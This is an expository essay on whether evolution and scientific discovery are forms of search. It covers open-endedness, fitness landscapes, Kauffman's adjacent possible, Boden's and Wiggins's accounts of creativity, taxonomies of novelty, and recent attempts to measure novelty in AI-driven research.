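Adding the noise up gives a different result, a random walk. A walker on an endless line tosses a coin before each step and moves one unit right for heads or left for tails. At time t, the best prediction of the walker's position at a later time T is the current position, and the average squared error is T − t, the same loss as in the student's case. The random walk therefore satisfies both conditions, although few people would call it creative.

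A finite game such as noughts and crosses can't pass the test forever. It has a limited number of strategies, so for an observer who has stopped learning, one of them must be the most surprising, and nothing that appears after it can be harder to predict. The same is true of Go, but Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time. AlphaGo, a program that improved by playing against itself, kept finding strategies that beat human experts, even those who had learned from its earlier ones, so Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for those experts. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from it.

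Physics journals are a harder case. Hughes and colleagues discuss a student who reads the papers of a single laboratory. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading earlier papers would help them predict later ones. Whole journals probably show the same pattern over the past few centuries. But the novelty condition also covers every future paper, so no historical record can establish it.

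Journals fail the strict learnability condition because one misleading paper can make the next good one harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version that only requires such setbacks to be unlikely, which physics could plausibly meet. A long series of fantasy novels with an increasingly intricate but consistent history could plausibly meet it too, because the definition does not require the artifacts to be true or useful.

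### Does "interesting" bring an objective back in?

Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting, and their definition represents that decision by the choice of loss. For example, a student learns from a paper's method and ignores its font. An observer could exclude the random walk in the same way, by ignoring the walker's position. But then whether a process counts as open-ended depends largely on the observer's prior judgement about what is worth predicting, and a critic can say that this judgement is itself an objective.

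Picbreeder invites the same objection, because its users chose pictures for a reason. Earle, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, repeated the experiment with AI models that can interpret images in place of the users. The project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, compares how widely the resulting pictures spread across a space of visual features:

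| Who chose the pictures | Visual coverage |
|---|---|
| Human users | 0.681 |
| The model, with 1,000 agents | 0.665 |
| The model, default settings | 0.614 |
| Nobody (random selection) | 0.612 |
| The model, with a longer memory | 0.512 |

With default settings, the model's choices added almost nothing to the variety that random selection produced, and with a longer memory they reduced it. In one of the longer-memory runs, the top-rated pictures were all soda-can lids, each with the maximum score of 5. The model's ratings had become much like a fixed objective. Many agents did far better, though some converged on busy textures that people would find hard to interpret.

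The objection is therefore right that "interesting" can hide an objective, particularly when a single judge has stable tastes. It is weaker when many judges disagree. One Picbreeder user may want a butterfly and another a car, but neither is a goal of the site as a whole, and one user can start a search from a picture that another abandoned.

### Fitness, truth and funding

Lehman and Stanley suggest that fitness, the obvious candidate for evolution's objective, is closer to a minimum standard. An organism has to reproduce, but any way of living that allows this can persist. A new way of living can also free an organism from competition, and in some species rare types have an advantage because mates prefer them. Lehman and Stanley therefore see evolution partly as a passive form of novelty search, though they acknowledge there is no evidence that it explicitly searches for novelty.

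Natural selection does more than impose a minimum standard, though. The pale moths in the earlier example could reproduce, yet the dark ones still made up a growing share of the population. Among organisms that compete for the same resources, fitness ranks them as an objective would.

Over longer periods, fitness is not a fixed objective, because other organisms change what it takes to reproduce. Fitness also differs from novelty, since a common type of bacterium can remain successful for a very long time, whereas novelty search would soon abandon it. Evolution is better described as many local competitions whose conditions keep changing than as a search for either fitness or novelty.

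Many scientists aim for truth, but they can't score theories by how close they are to it without already knowing the true theory. They can score how well a theory agrees with existing experiments. That score may mislead them in the way Lehman and Stanley describe if a promising new theory at first fits the data less well than an old one refined for decades.

Single projects often do have objectives, and these can work well. Watson and Crick wanted the structure of one molecule, and that goal helped them decide which evidence mattered. Most of their intermediate results, such as the helix and the shapes of the bases, were recognisable parts of the answer. The stepping-stone argument applies much better to results that are many steps away. Nobody could have planned the route from early studies of magnetism to the computer, because the people who began it had no idea of a computer.

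Funding can make a project's objective a condition for doing the research. An agency that scores every proposal by its expected progress towards a stated result would reject stepping stones that don't resemble that result. Science has many funders with different aims, and researchers often use a result for something its funder never intended, so funding does not give science as a whole a single objective. The experiments with mazes and pictures can't show how much research should go ahead without a target. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the harder maze, which takes little computing, but few laboratories could afford that many experiments.

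## The view that neither is search, because the possibilities cannot be listed in advance

Novelty search needs no goal, but a programmer still has to decide which features of behaviour the program will compare. Stuart Kauffman argues that nobody could do the same for evolution, because it keeps producing features that nobody could have named beforehand. His criticism of the search picture is surprising because he helped develop the NK model, the standard model of rugged fitness landscapes, in the late 1980s. Kaznatcheev later used that model to prove that some climbs are exponentially long.

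### From physics to biology

Physicists usually describe a system by first defining its phase space, the set of all the states it could be in. For a ball on a billiard table, a state is the ball's position and momentum (mass times velocity). The phase space contains every possible combination of the two. Newton's laws and the ball's present state determine its path through this space.

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that biologists cannot do this for evolution:

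1. To derive a system's path from a law, we must first fix the space of its possible states.
2. In evolution, the states that matter are the traits and functions of organisms, because selection acts on whole organisms and on what their parts do for them.
3. Evolution keeps creating new functions, often by exaptation, the reuse of an existing trait.
4. Nobody can list beforehand all the functions that a trait might come to have.
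5. So nobody can fix the space of evolution's possible states, and no law determines its path.

If this is right, evolution has no fixed space to search either.

Longo and colleagues argue that in evolution we don't know what can happen, let alone what will happen. A die roll is also unpredictable, but we know its six possible results, and its symmetry makes them equally likely. Astronomers cannot predict the far future of two planets around a star, because tiny differences in their starting positions grow too large, but they can describe every possible state by the planets' positions and speeds.

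They also point out that the universe will never try most of its possibilities. Making every protein 200 amino acids long would take more than 10^39 times the universe's lifetime, even if all its particles did nothing else. But these proteins form a definite set of 20^200 sequences, so their number does not support the fourth premise. Longo and colleagues accept a similar point about glass, which never passes through all its possible arrangements as it cools, although physicists can describe them all in one fixed space. Their case therefore depends on whether anyone could list the possible functions.

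### The swim bladder

Many fish have a swim bladder, a sac of gas that lets them hover at one depth. In Kauffman's favourite example, it evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, which left a sac containing both air and water. The balance between the two affected how well the fish floated, so an organ for breathing could come to control buoyancy.

Kauffman, in *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, says that nobody could deduce a lung's use for buoyancy from its use in breathing. That is too strong if he means that nobody could have foreseen it, since an engineer who knew why boats float could work out that a sac of air would help a fish stay up. But foreseeing one use of a lung is much easier than listing them all. Longo and colleagues argue that nobody could name every exaptation that might occur in humans over the next three million years, because nobody could name all the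 environments in which our descendants might live, or know when the list was complete. Their argument is persuasive, but it relies on intuition and doesn't prove that such a list is impossible.

Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for what can be reached in one step from what now exists. Once there were lungfish, the swim bladder was in the adjacent possible. Once there were swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside one. Selection improved the bladder because it helped fish to float, not because a worm might live in it. Evolution can therefore create opportunities for further evolution without selecting for them.

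Longo and colleagues say that the swim bladder "enables" the worm to evolve but does not cause it to. When a billiard ball hits the edge of the table, the edge causes it to change direction, and Newton's laws give the new path. A swim bladder has no such effect on worms, and which of its features matter depends on what kind of organism evolves to live in it. Longo and colleagues still speak of causes when one difference produces another. For example, a bacterium causes pneumonia, while a weak lung or a poor immune system enables the bacterium to multiply.

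Like the swim bladder, two bones of an ancient double jaw acquired a new use when they became bones of the middle ear. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The Third Transition in Science*, add feathers, which kept animals warm before any of them flew, and enzymes that became the transparent proteins in the lens of the eye. These examples establish the third premise, but biologists recognised each new use only after it had appeared.

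### Screwdrivers and markets

Kauffman and Longo later extended the argument to human invention. In *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, Felin, Kauffman and colleagues (2014) reject the idea that entrepreneurs search a landscape of opportunities. They mainly criticize Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people have limited information and computing power, and so look for an acceptable option instead of comparing them all. They agree that nobody can compare every option, but object that models built on Simon's idea treat the options as if they already existed and the only difficulty were the time it takes to go through them.

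Felin and colleagues ask the reader to list the uses of a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, wedge a door or open a can of paint. Someone can tie it to a stick to make a fish spear, then rent the spear to local people for 5 per cent of the catch. They claim that no algorithm could complete this list, and that new products and businesses come from the uses nobody has listed. They connect this to the frame problem, the long-standing problem in artificial intelligence of specifying which facts and actions are relevant in a given situation. A faster computer still cannot compare options that are missing from the list.

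Kauffman and Roli find the same assumption in Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's 1954 proof that, under certain conditions, there is a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good at once. The proof covers all possible goods, including conditional ones such as a kilogram of apples delivered to your door only if it rains in Shanghai on 15 March. But Kauffman and Roli estimate that the number of goods has grown from a few thousand to billions over the past 50,000 years, and nobody at the start of that period could have put a price on later goods such as the screwdriver.

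Felin and colleagues concede that people can list all the options in some narrow settings. They also accept that particular novelties may arise through trial and error, which weakens their case against search. Someone who tries a screwdriver as a fish spear, and keeps using it because it catches fish, has produced a candidate, evaluated it and retained it. The objection applies to modellers' attempts to set out the possibilities beforehand, but not to this process.

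### Organisms that change their own environment

Richard Lewontin objected to the map for a different reason. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, deny that organisms evolve by solving "fixed problems posed by the environment". Lewontin expressed the disagreement in two pairs of equations, which Fromhage and Houston (2022) reproduce in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*. In these equations, O is the organism, E is the environment, and f and g are the rules by which each changes over time.

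| | Change in organisms | Change in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| The view Lewontin rejected | dO/dt = f(O, E) | dE/dt = g(E) |
| Lewontin's alternative | dO/dt = f(O, E) | dE/dt = g(O, E) |

In the first row, the environment changes according to its own laws, whatever the organisms do. In the second, organisms also change the environment that selects them, as beavers do when they build dams. *Moving away from misleading metaphors* reports that Lewontin compared such a landscape to a trampoline, whose surface changes shape under anyone who walks across it.

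The philosopher Denis Walsh goes further and argues that an organism's abilities partly determine what its environment is. Porpoises and paramecia (single-celled organisms about a fifth of a millimetre long) both swim, but water flows easily around a porpoise, while to a paramecium it is like syrup would be to us. A porpoise pushes itself forward with its tail, while a paramecium spirals through the water by beating rows of tiny hairs. They have therefore solved different problems in moving through water. Kauffman and Roli adopt Walsh's view that affordances, which are possibilities for action such as sitting on a flat surface, exist only in relation to an organism that could use them.

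Fromhage and Houston reply that Lewontin's first pair of equations misrepresents standard evolutionary theory. Darwin devoted a book in 1881 to earthworms and the soil they transform. Fromhage and Houston also argue that adaptation can build up while the environment changes. Sharp eyes and fast reflexes, for example, may keep helping a predator as the climate warms or cools. In their view, beavers that evolve to build dams are adapting to streams without dams, since a beaver would gain little by building in a landscape that people had already filled with dams.

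Changes that organisms make to their environment are also a weaker objection to the search view than functions that cannot be listed in advance. Longo and colleagues observe that a river shapes the banks that guide its flow, yet physicists can still describe it within a fixed space because they know all the relevant variables. Lewontin's second pair of equations likewise can be used only once someone has decided what O and E stand for. *Moving away from misleading metaphors* describes work by Tanaka and colleagues, who built a model with two landscapes that allows for both natural selection and the changes organisms make, and applied it to three cases of microbial evolution. A population can search a landscape that changes. The difficulty is greater if organisms create conditions that matter in ways nobody could have named, as with the worm in the swim bladder, but then the difficulty comes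 from the fourth premise.

### New words for new problems

The sociologist Harry Collins makes a similar argument about science. His 2026 article *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* distinguishes work in a "closed space", which has fixed rules, agreed models or clean data, from work in which scientists must still decide what to look for and what counts as a result. Chess is a closed space, and so is much of molecular biology, which Collins calls "hypernormal" science because researchers agree on the entities and relationships and explore more and more of them. When Kepler studied the planets, by contrast, astronomers still had to separate data from noise.

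Collins argues that scientists at the frontier meet problems nobody foresaw and have to invent language to describe them, which no individual can do alone because a language belongs to the group that speaks it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, support this with a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they ignored a paper from the fringe of their field. The physicists relied on tacit knowledge they had built up by talking to one another. The study is good evidence that scientists learn from their community how to judge a paper, but it does not show that they needed new words to do so.

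Collins directs the argument at artificial intelligence, but it also bears on whether people search a space of theories. If future theories will use concepts nobody has formed yet, nobody can now write down the space that contains them. The history of physics supports him. Longo and colleagues stress that phase spaces are inventions. Physicists had to decide to describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature before they could write laws relating the three. The first premise is therefore true of a finished theory in physics, but not of the research that produced it. Nobody in 1600 could have listed a theory about entropy, which physicists defined only in the nineteenth century.

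A list of all possible strings of symbols, starting with the shortest, would eventually include every textbook on entropy that anyone will ever write. Someone could object that the list therefore includes every possible theory, since a theory is a string of symbols. But a reader in 1600 could not have understood the textbooks or picked them out from the nonsense, because the list would not supply the concepts.

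### Listing genomes

Defenders of the search view can make the same argument more successfully in biology. If someone wrote out all DNA sequences in order of length, every possible genome would eventually appear, so the space of genomes is definite even though genomes grow and shrink.

A list of all possible genomes would not be a list of all possible organisms. Levins and Lewontin argue that development also depends on the environment and on chance, in reply to a leading molecular biologist who believed in 1982 that a large enough computer could, in principle, work out an organism from its complete DNA. Fruit flies with normal genes have about 1,100 light-receptor cells in an eye if they develop at 15°C, and about 750 at 30°C. The left and right sides of a single fly usually differ slightly, even though they have the same genes and practically the same surroundings. A genome therefore has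 a fitness, or height on the landscape, only under particular conditions, which include other organisms that may not have evolved yet. A complete list of sequences made long before any fish had a swim bladder would have included the genomes of fish with swim bladders, but it would not have shown that those fish would float well.

Natural selection does not need such a mark. Fish that could hover with less effort left more offspring, whether or not anyone had thought of buoyancy as a function. Biologists need that concept only to explain what happened.

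A search can also generate its space as it goes. A chess program applies the rules to the current position and examines the positions that result, without listing all possible games. Longo and colleagues give an answer to such cases in their discussion of physics. Each particle in a gas adds six dimensions to the phase space, three for its position and three for its momentum, so the number of dimensions changes as particles enter or leave. They say this causes no serious difficulty, because physicists already know what kinds of particle might arrive and what properties they would have. Similarly, a chess program may reach a position that nobody has seen, but the rules already determine how each piece in it can move.

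Their answer shows that a space can grow even though somebody has defined it in advance. Evolution is like the chess program in how it generates sequences, since copying, mutation and recombination produce new genomes from old ones in ways that biologists can describe. No comparable rule generates functions. But evolution is a search as long as it generates genomes and the world tests the organisms that grow from them.

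### Possibilities that nobody knows

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, and on what "cannot list" means in it. Kauffman says that the uses of a thing have no order, that nobody can deduce one from another, and that nobody can list them all. For example, knowing that an engine block can serve as a paperweight does not tell anyone that it can also crack open a coconut. But the first two properties do not establish the third. Anyone can list the contents of a kitchen drawer, even though they have no natural order and nobody could deduce the corkscrew from the spoons.

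Felin and colleagues also describe the set of adjacent possible directions as "extremely large, though not infinite". If we can describe a finite set in symbols, some program prints all its members, because someone could write the members into the program. So the claim that no algorithm can list the possibilities must mean either that nobody could know beforehand which program was the right one or, as Longo and colleagues suggest, that the descriptions would need names and meanings that do not exist yet. Both are serious limits on what we can know. For example, nobody can calculate the probability that evolution will produce a particular function without a list of outcomes. But neither shows that the possibilities do not form a space.

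To show that, Kauffman needs a claim about what possibilities are. The philosopher van der Merwe, in *Stuart Kauffman’s Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, grants him his premises and asks whether his conclusions are consistent. Kauffman treats possibilities as real before they become actual, so that once there were lungfish, the swim bladder already existed as a possibility. Van der Merwe asks what determines which possibilities exist, and finds a difficulty with each of three answers:

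- **Natural law.** Kauffman holds that life evolves free of such laws, and that any special laws of life emerge along with it.
- **Human intuition.** Minds are themselves products of evolution, and Kauffman says that we do not know what can happen.
- **Nothing at all.** The adjacent possible could then contain flying spaghetti monsters and cannibal zombies, which Kauffman would presumably reject.

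Van der Merwe also argues that Kauffman's account of purpose is circular. Kauffman and the philosopher Philip Clayton set out five physical conditions under which purpose arises, but one of them is "choice and action", which already involves purpose.

Kauffman has more options on natural law than this suggests, because a law can limit what happens without determining it. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual-motion machines but does not determine which machines people will build. Kauffman could therefore say that physics and the organisms alive today limit what can evolve next. But then there would be a definite set of possible next steps at every moment, whether or not anyone could list it. The definition of a search space does not require anyone to know what is in it.

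Van der Merwe suggests that Kauffman's followers could give up the metaphysics and keep a purely empirical theory, though they would probably find it disappointing. The empirical theory is more convincing on the question of search. It implies that a fitness landscape is reliable only while the conditions and functions its makers chose remain the relevant ones. Papkou and colleagues could map the DHFR landscape because they had decided beforehand to measure growth in one antibiotic. At the time of the first cells, nobody could have mapped the landscape between them and the first fish, because fitness along the way depended on organisms and ways of life that did not yet exist. Kauffman and Roli set a similar limit for ecology, where equations for a fixed set of species can hold over periods too short for those species to gain or lose important traits.

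## What makes a discovery genuinely new

Kauffman's argument concerns functions that nobody could have named in advance, but most new things are new in a weaker sense. A bacterium can carry a DNA sequence that has never existed before and live just as its parent did. A theory can be new to everyone and still be false. Whether a search can produce real novelty depends on who the result must be new to, how it must differ from what came before, which description we compare it with, and whether it must also be true or useful.

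### New to whom, and in what way

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea has psychological novelty if it is new to the person who has it, and historical novelty if, as far as we know, nobody had it before. In Boden's example, a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a frayed sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but that did not help the girl think of it. Psychologists want to know how people like her reach ideas that are new to them, whereas historians care about who came first.

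Novelty in science also differs from novelty in evolution. The first eukaryotic cell (a cell with a nucleus, like ours) was a new thing in the world, but when Johann Galle identified Neptune in 1846, the planet was billions of years old and only the knowledge of it was new. Galileo had recorded Neptune in the winter of 1612–13 but mistook it for a star.

Boden describes three ways of reaching a new idea. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. The second is to explore a "conceptual space", a structured style of thought such as chess, the sonnet or a branch of chemistry, and find ideas that its rules already allow. The third is to transform the space by changing its rules, so that people can have thoughts that were impossible before. Her standard example is Kekulé's proposal that the benzene molecule is a ring,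 because chemists had previously thought that carbon atoms formed chains.

### Searching for a new space

A search can only find what is in its space. If transformation really differs from exploration, some discoveries might therefore lie beyond any search. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, examined this by putting Boden's account into formal terms:

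- U is the universe of all possible concepts.
- R is the set of rules that decides which members of U belong to the conceptual space, C.
- T is the set of rules by which a particular person moves from one concept to another.
- E is the set of rules for judging a concept's value.

Kekulé changed R by allowing rings, but not E, since chemists still judged a structure by whether it explained the chemical data. A music student who learns to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach changes T, because the student's technique improves while the rules of the style stay the same. Boden had not separated R from T. Separating them allows for concepts that belong to the space but that a particular person's technique never reaches.

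Wiggins then treats the rules themselves as candidates:

1. Write R and T as strings of symbols in some language.
2. The set of all such strings contains every alternative set of rules that the language can express.
3. Use a second set of rules to move from one version of R and T to another.
4. Value a new version if it gives access to a concept that E values and that was out of reach before.

Transforming a space of concepts is the same as exploring a space of such spaces, because the search has the same form, with sets of rules in place of concepts. Suppose a chemist's rule set R consists of three yes-or-no rules, one of which determines whether atoms may form rings. There are then eight possible versions of R, and the chemist could try each one to see whether it allows a structure that explains benzene.

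The result refutes the claim that changing a conceptual space is inherently not search, but it does not show that every such change is within reach. Wiggins assumes that U contains all possible concepts and that someone has a language, with a fixed interpretation, in which to write the rules. Collins's argument that scientists at the frontier have to invent new language counts against the second assumption. A weaker claim still holds, that a searcher who can't vary its rules R and T will never find some ideas.

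Wiggins also denies that transformation is always a greater achievement than exploration. A change of rules might add only one dull concept to the space, while exploration might find something so well hidden that everyone else had missed it. Boden thinks a computer program can easily make transformations by altering its own rules at random, and that the difficulty is in stating clearly what makes a result good.

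Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need*, replace the rules about what belongs to a space with the probability of reaching each new idea from those already found. A transformation changes these probabilities. On this account, an "impossible" idea is a very improbable one, which a long enough exploration might have reached without a transformation. They think Kekulé could always have thought of the benzene ring, but was unlikely to because it was so unusual. They still consider transformation important, because people get stuck and need a new way of looking at a problem, but they expect the search for one to be much slower than ordinary exploration.

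Wiggins adds that true transformation requires a creator who is in some sense aware of the rules, and puts happy accidents in a separate category. This requirement would exclude evolution. But the four steps above require only rules that can vary and a way of selecting among them. Evolution has both, since the genes that affect how organisms mutate and recombine also mutate.

### New relative to which description

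Biologists have a similar problem with the word "new", and two closely related schemes address it by comparing each change with a model. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) starts with a model of the system, such as a list of the species on an island and their population sizes. It adds a meta-model, which lists the kinds of thing the model may contain, such as species and populations. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) adapts this scheme and renames its three types of novelty, because words such as "innovation" and "emergence" have many other meanings. The new names are also close to Boden's.

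| What the change requires | Banzhaf and colleagues | Taylor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it fits the existing model | Variation | Exploratory | A finch's beak gets larger |
| A new model built from existing concepts | Innovation | Expansive | A new species joins an ecosystem |
| A new concept in the meta-model | Emergence | Transformational | Single cells form multicellular organisms |

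Taylor identifies the biologist Conrad Waddington as a forerunner. Waddington argued in 1969 that for evolution to be open-ended, mutations must "actually be able to rewrite the programmes", not just insert new values into existing ones.

Whether a change is an innovation or only a variation depends on the model as well as the event. In an example from Banzhaf and colleagues, the extinction of a species is an innovation if biologists delete the species from their model (the term covers losses as well as gains), but only a variation if they keep it with a population of zero. People who agree on a model can also agree on what falls outside it, so novelty is not a matter of taste. But a claim that something is "truly new" is incomplete until someone says which model it is new to.

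The two schemes also differ over when to update the model. Banzhaf and colleagues compare each change with the current model, while Taylor compares every change with the initial one. For example, multicellular life evolved separately in animals and in plants. Banzhaf and colleagues count the first case as an emergence and the second as an innovation, because the second adds another entity at an existing level. Taylor counts both as transformational, because each transition opens up further possibilities, whether or not something similar has happened before.

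### Is everything recombination?

Some people object that nothing is really new because everything consists of old parts. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) traces the idea that invention is combination at least to Jacques Hadamard's survey of how mathematicians, scientists and composers described their own thinking. The premise is largely true. Proteins consist mostly of the same twenty amino acids, most new sentences contain only old words, and each line of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. Banzhaf and colleagues accept that every novelty ultimately connects to variations at the lowest level.

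Something made entirely of old parts can still be new, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack. All the DHFR variants that Papkou and colleagues made used the same amino acids, but only about 7 per cent of them worked as enzymes. "The dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog" contain the same words, yet one can be true while the other is false. If old parts ruled out novelty, the first living cell would not have been new, since its atoms already existed.

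A new arrangement is easy to produce. A random chain of 300 amino acids is almost certain to be new and useless. Boden makes this point about ideas when she says that the ideas in a creative combination need some intelligible link that people find worth having, unlike marbles shaken in a bag.

Negative numbers show how a combination of old parts can add something. Mathematicians can define −2 using only the counting numbers, as the pair (3, 5), meaning "3 minus 5". The pair contains nothing new, but with negative numbers the equation x + 5 = 3 has a solution. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, propose a general test for when a new concept earns its place. It has two conditions:

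- **Compression:** the length of the concept's definition, plus the length of all the solutions that use it, is less than the length of the solutions without it.
- **Feasibility:** some problems that a searcher could not solve within a given budget become solvable within that budget.

For example, suppose ten proofs take 100 symbols each, and a new definition takes 20 symbols to state but shortens each proof to 80. The total falls from 1,000 symbols to 820, which meets the first condition.

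The two conditions do not work well together as stated, because Cao and Yang treat the solution to an unsolvable problem as infinitely long. If the concept makes such a problem solvable, the old total was infinite. The first condition then holds automatically if no unsolvable problems remain, even if the concept makes every other solution longer. If one problem remains unsolvable, the new total is also infinite and the concept fails. The test would work better if it measured compression only on the problems that were solvable before. The idea behind it still answers the objection well, because whether a combination counts as new depends on what people can do with it, not on where its parts came from.

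### Does a proof discover anything?

The objection that researchers only retrieve what was already there seems strongest in mathematics, where the axioms imply every theorem that anyone can prove from them. A program that applied the rules of inference in every possible order would eventually print every proof.

Wang and Buehler (2026), in *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science*, distinguish retrieval, search and discovery. Retrieval brings in an item from an existing collection. Search finds a new object or path within a fixed "schema", which lists the permitted types of object and the operations on them. Discovery changes the schema. Someone who looks up Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has retrieved it, while someone who works it out without having seen it has searched. The proof is new to the second person, although it is more than two thousand years old.

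A proof can follow from the axioms without anyone knowing it. If a proof has 50 steps, with ten possible moves at each, a computer that checked a billion sequences every second would need more than 10^23 times the age of the universe to try them all. In Wiggins's terms, the theorem belongs to the space, but there may be no practical technique that leads to it.

Wang and Buehler's definition of discovery excludes every proof within a fixed formal system, however difficult or surprising. This is too strict for the ordinary sense of the word, since such a proof can settle a question that nobody could answer before. But the definition does capture an important difference between proofs that use existing concepts and proofs that require a new one. This difference is a matter of degree, because replacing each newly defined term in a proof with its definition gives a longer proof in the old vocabulary.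 The longer proof may be far too long for anyone to find, which is why Cao and Yang's second condition mentions a budget.

### Four examples

The table applies the schemes to a new mutation that causes antibiotic resistance, the eukaryotic cell, Neptune and general relativity. Banzhaf and colleagues themselves classify a changed gene variant as variation and the eukaryotic cell as emergence. Boden, Wiggins, and Wang and Buehler wrote about minds and research, so their schemes apply to the biological examples only by analogy.

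| | Resistance mutation | Eukaryotic cell | Neptune | General relativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boden | Exploration | Combination and transformation | Exploration | Transformation, with some combination |
| Wiggins | Exploration | Change of R | Exploration, perhaps with a change of T | Change of R |
| Banzhaf and colleagues | Variation | Emergence | Variation or innovation | Emergence |
| Taylor | Exploratory | Transformational | Exploratory or expansive | Transformational |
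| Wang and Buehler | Search | Discovery | Search | Discovery |

A resistance mutation that changes one base in the DHFR gene produces a sequence that was already among the 262,144 on the landscape. But if a hospital's model includes no resistant bacteria, the same mutation would force the hospital to add a new type. Resistance that arises through gene duplication would be an innovation even in the genetic model, because Banzhaf and colleagues list gene duplication as an innovation. They also exclude variation from open-endedness, whereas Taylor counts a continuing supply of useful variations as one kind of open-endedness.

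The eukaryotic cell arose when one cell took in another, which became the mitochondrion and supplies most of the cell's energy. It was both a combination of two existing cells and one of the largest changes in the history of life. Boden's categories overlap here, because "combination" describes how something came about and "transformation" describes what it changed.

The schemes disagree most about Neptune. Astronomers had noticed that Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. Galle found it within a degree of that position. Neptune obeyed the same laws as the other planets, so it changed neither the concepts of astronomy nor its rules. Whether it was a variation or an innovation depends on whether the model treats the number of planets as a variable or lists each planet by name.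 Inferring an unseen planet from its pull on another was arguably a new technique, which would be a change in Wiggins's T. Wang and Buehler would have to call the episode a search, although astronomers rightly call it a discovery.

General relativity comes closest to satisfying every definition of a radical change. Newton had described gravity as a force, and Einstein described it as the curvature of space and time. The theory also meets Wang and Buehler's further requirement that a discovery preserve the old evidence, because its predictions nearly match Newton's where gravity is weak and speeds are low. But the mathematics of curved spaces was already about sixty years old, so a mathematician could see the theory as a new combination of existing ideas.

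### New and true

In 1859 Le Verrier used the same method to explain why Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's laws predicted. He proposed that another unseen planet, later named Vulcan, was responsible. This idea was as new as his prediction of Neptune had been, but Vulcan does not exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for Mercury's orbit without it. None of the types of novelty distinguishes the two predictions, which is why Boden's definition of creativity requires value as well as novelty, and why Wiggins uses a separate set of rules to judge value.

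The score that guides a search is often a poor test of what it finds. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026), a paper on automated research, distinguishes the signal used to choose where to look next from the evidence used to decide whether a result counts as a discovery. A search that tries thousands of candidates will favour some that score well by luck, so confirming a discovery requires evidence that the search has not already used. Astronomers used Le Verrier's calculation to decide where to look for a planet, but they needed telescope observations to establish whether it was there.

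Kekulé's ring and Einstein's theory could both explain observations that people already wanted to explain, but the right test for a new concept may not exist yet. Cao and Yang argue that concepts such as entropy and the gene owe much of their value to later theories and experiments that nobody could have described without them. They call this the "verifier gap" and suggest keeping some apparently useless concepts long enough to see whether they prove useful. This is the stepping-stone argument applied to concepts, and it has the same weakness, since nobody can keep everything.

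### Attempts to measure novelty

Wang and Buehler tested their account on a system that looks for a formula to predict which parts of a protein are most flexible. One half of the system, the Breaker, chooses proteins likely to expose faults in the current formula, and the other half, the Builder, proposes changes. The system accepts a change only if it reduces

L(M, D) = L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the formula and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data given the formula. A more complicated formula therefore has to pay for itself by fitting the data better.

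The system accepted three revisions, which saved 9.0, 37.3 and 54.3 bits. The final formula is B = −0.133 + 0.224 × φ × ψ, where B is the flexibility of one part of the protein compared with the rest, φ is how soft the protein is at that point, and ψ is how much that point takes part in the protein's slowest large-scale movement. Because φ is multiplied by ψ, softness affects flexibility only where the protein also takes part in this movement. If ψ is 0, B is −0.133 however soft the protein is there.

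Wang and Buehler class this as a discovery because the schema gained a new operation, which multiplies φ by ψ. Both quantities were derived from ones already in the schema. But BACON also multiplied two old quantities when it found Kepler's third law, and by the same definition it was only searching, because its programmers had included multiplication among its rules. Wang and Buehler's analysis also lists another product in the first revision, which the system later dropped. Their formal distinction between search and discovery is precise once someone has fixed the schema, but whoever writes the schema can change which results count as discoveries. The 54.3 bits measure how much better the new formula describes the data, not how novel it is.

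*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a similar standard for new representations, crediting them, for example, when they improve predictions on unseen data or carry over to other problems. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) instead measures how hard it is to form a representation, by comparing runs in which an AI system is given the right representation with runs in which it has to find one itself.

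In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measure novelty relative to a community of researchers. They broke 16,068 papers on large language models into 273 recurring ideas, which gives 3,353,896 possible combinations of three. One model estimates whether a combination is coherent, meaning that its ideas could plausibly belong in the same paper. A second estimates whether any existing group of authors is likely to think of it. They look for combinations that are coherent but that no existing group is likely to think of.

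Artiles and colleagues tested both models by building them from work published before 2025 and checking their choices against papers from 2025. The choices made up less than 1 per cent of the possible combinations, but included those that appeared in 2025 at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, the best rate was 3.24 times chance, so predicting real novelty was much harder. Even these combinations were published within a year, so they were evidently within someone's reach. Because the list of 273 ideas is fixed, the method can detect new combinations but not a new idea that belongs on the list.

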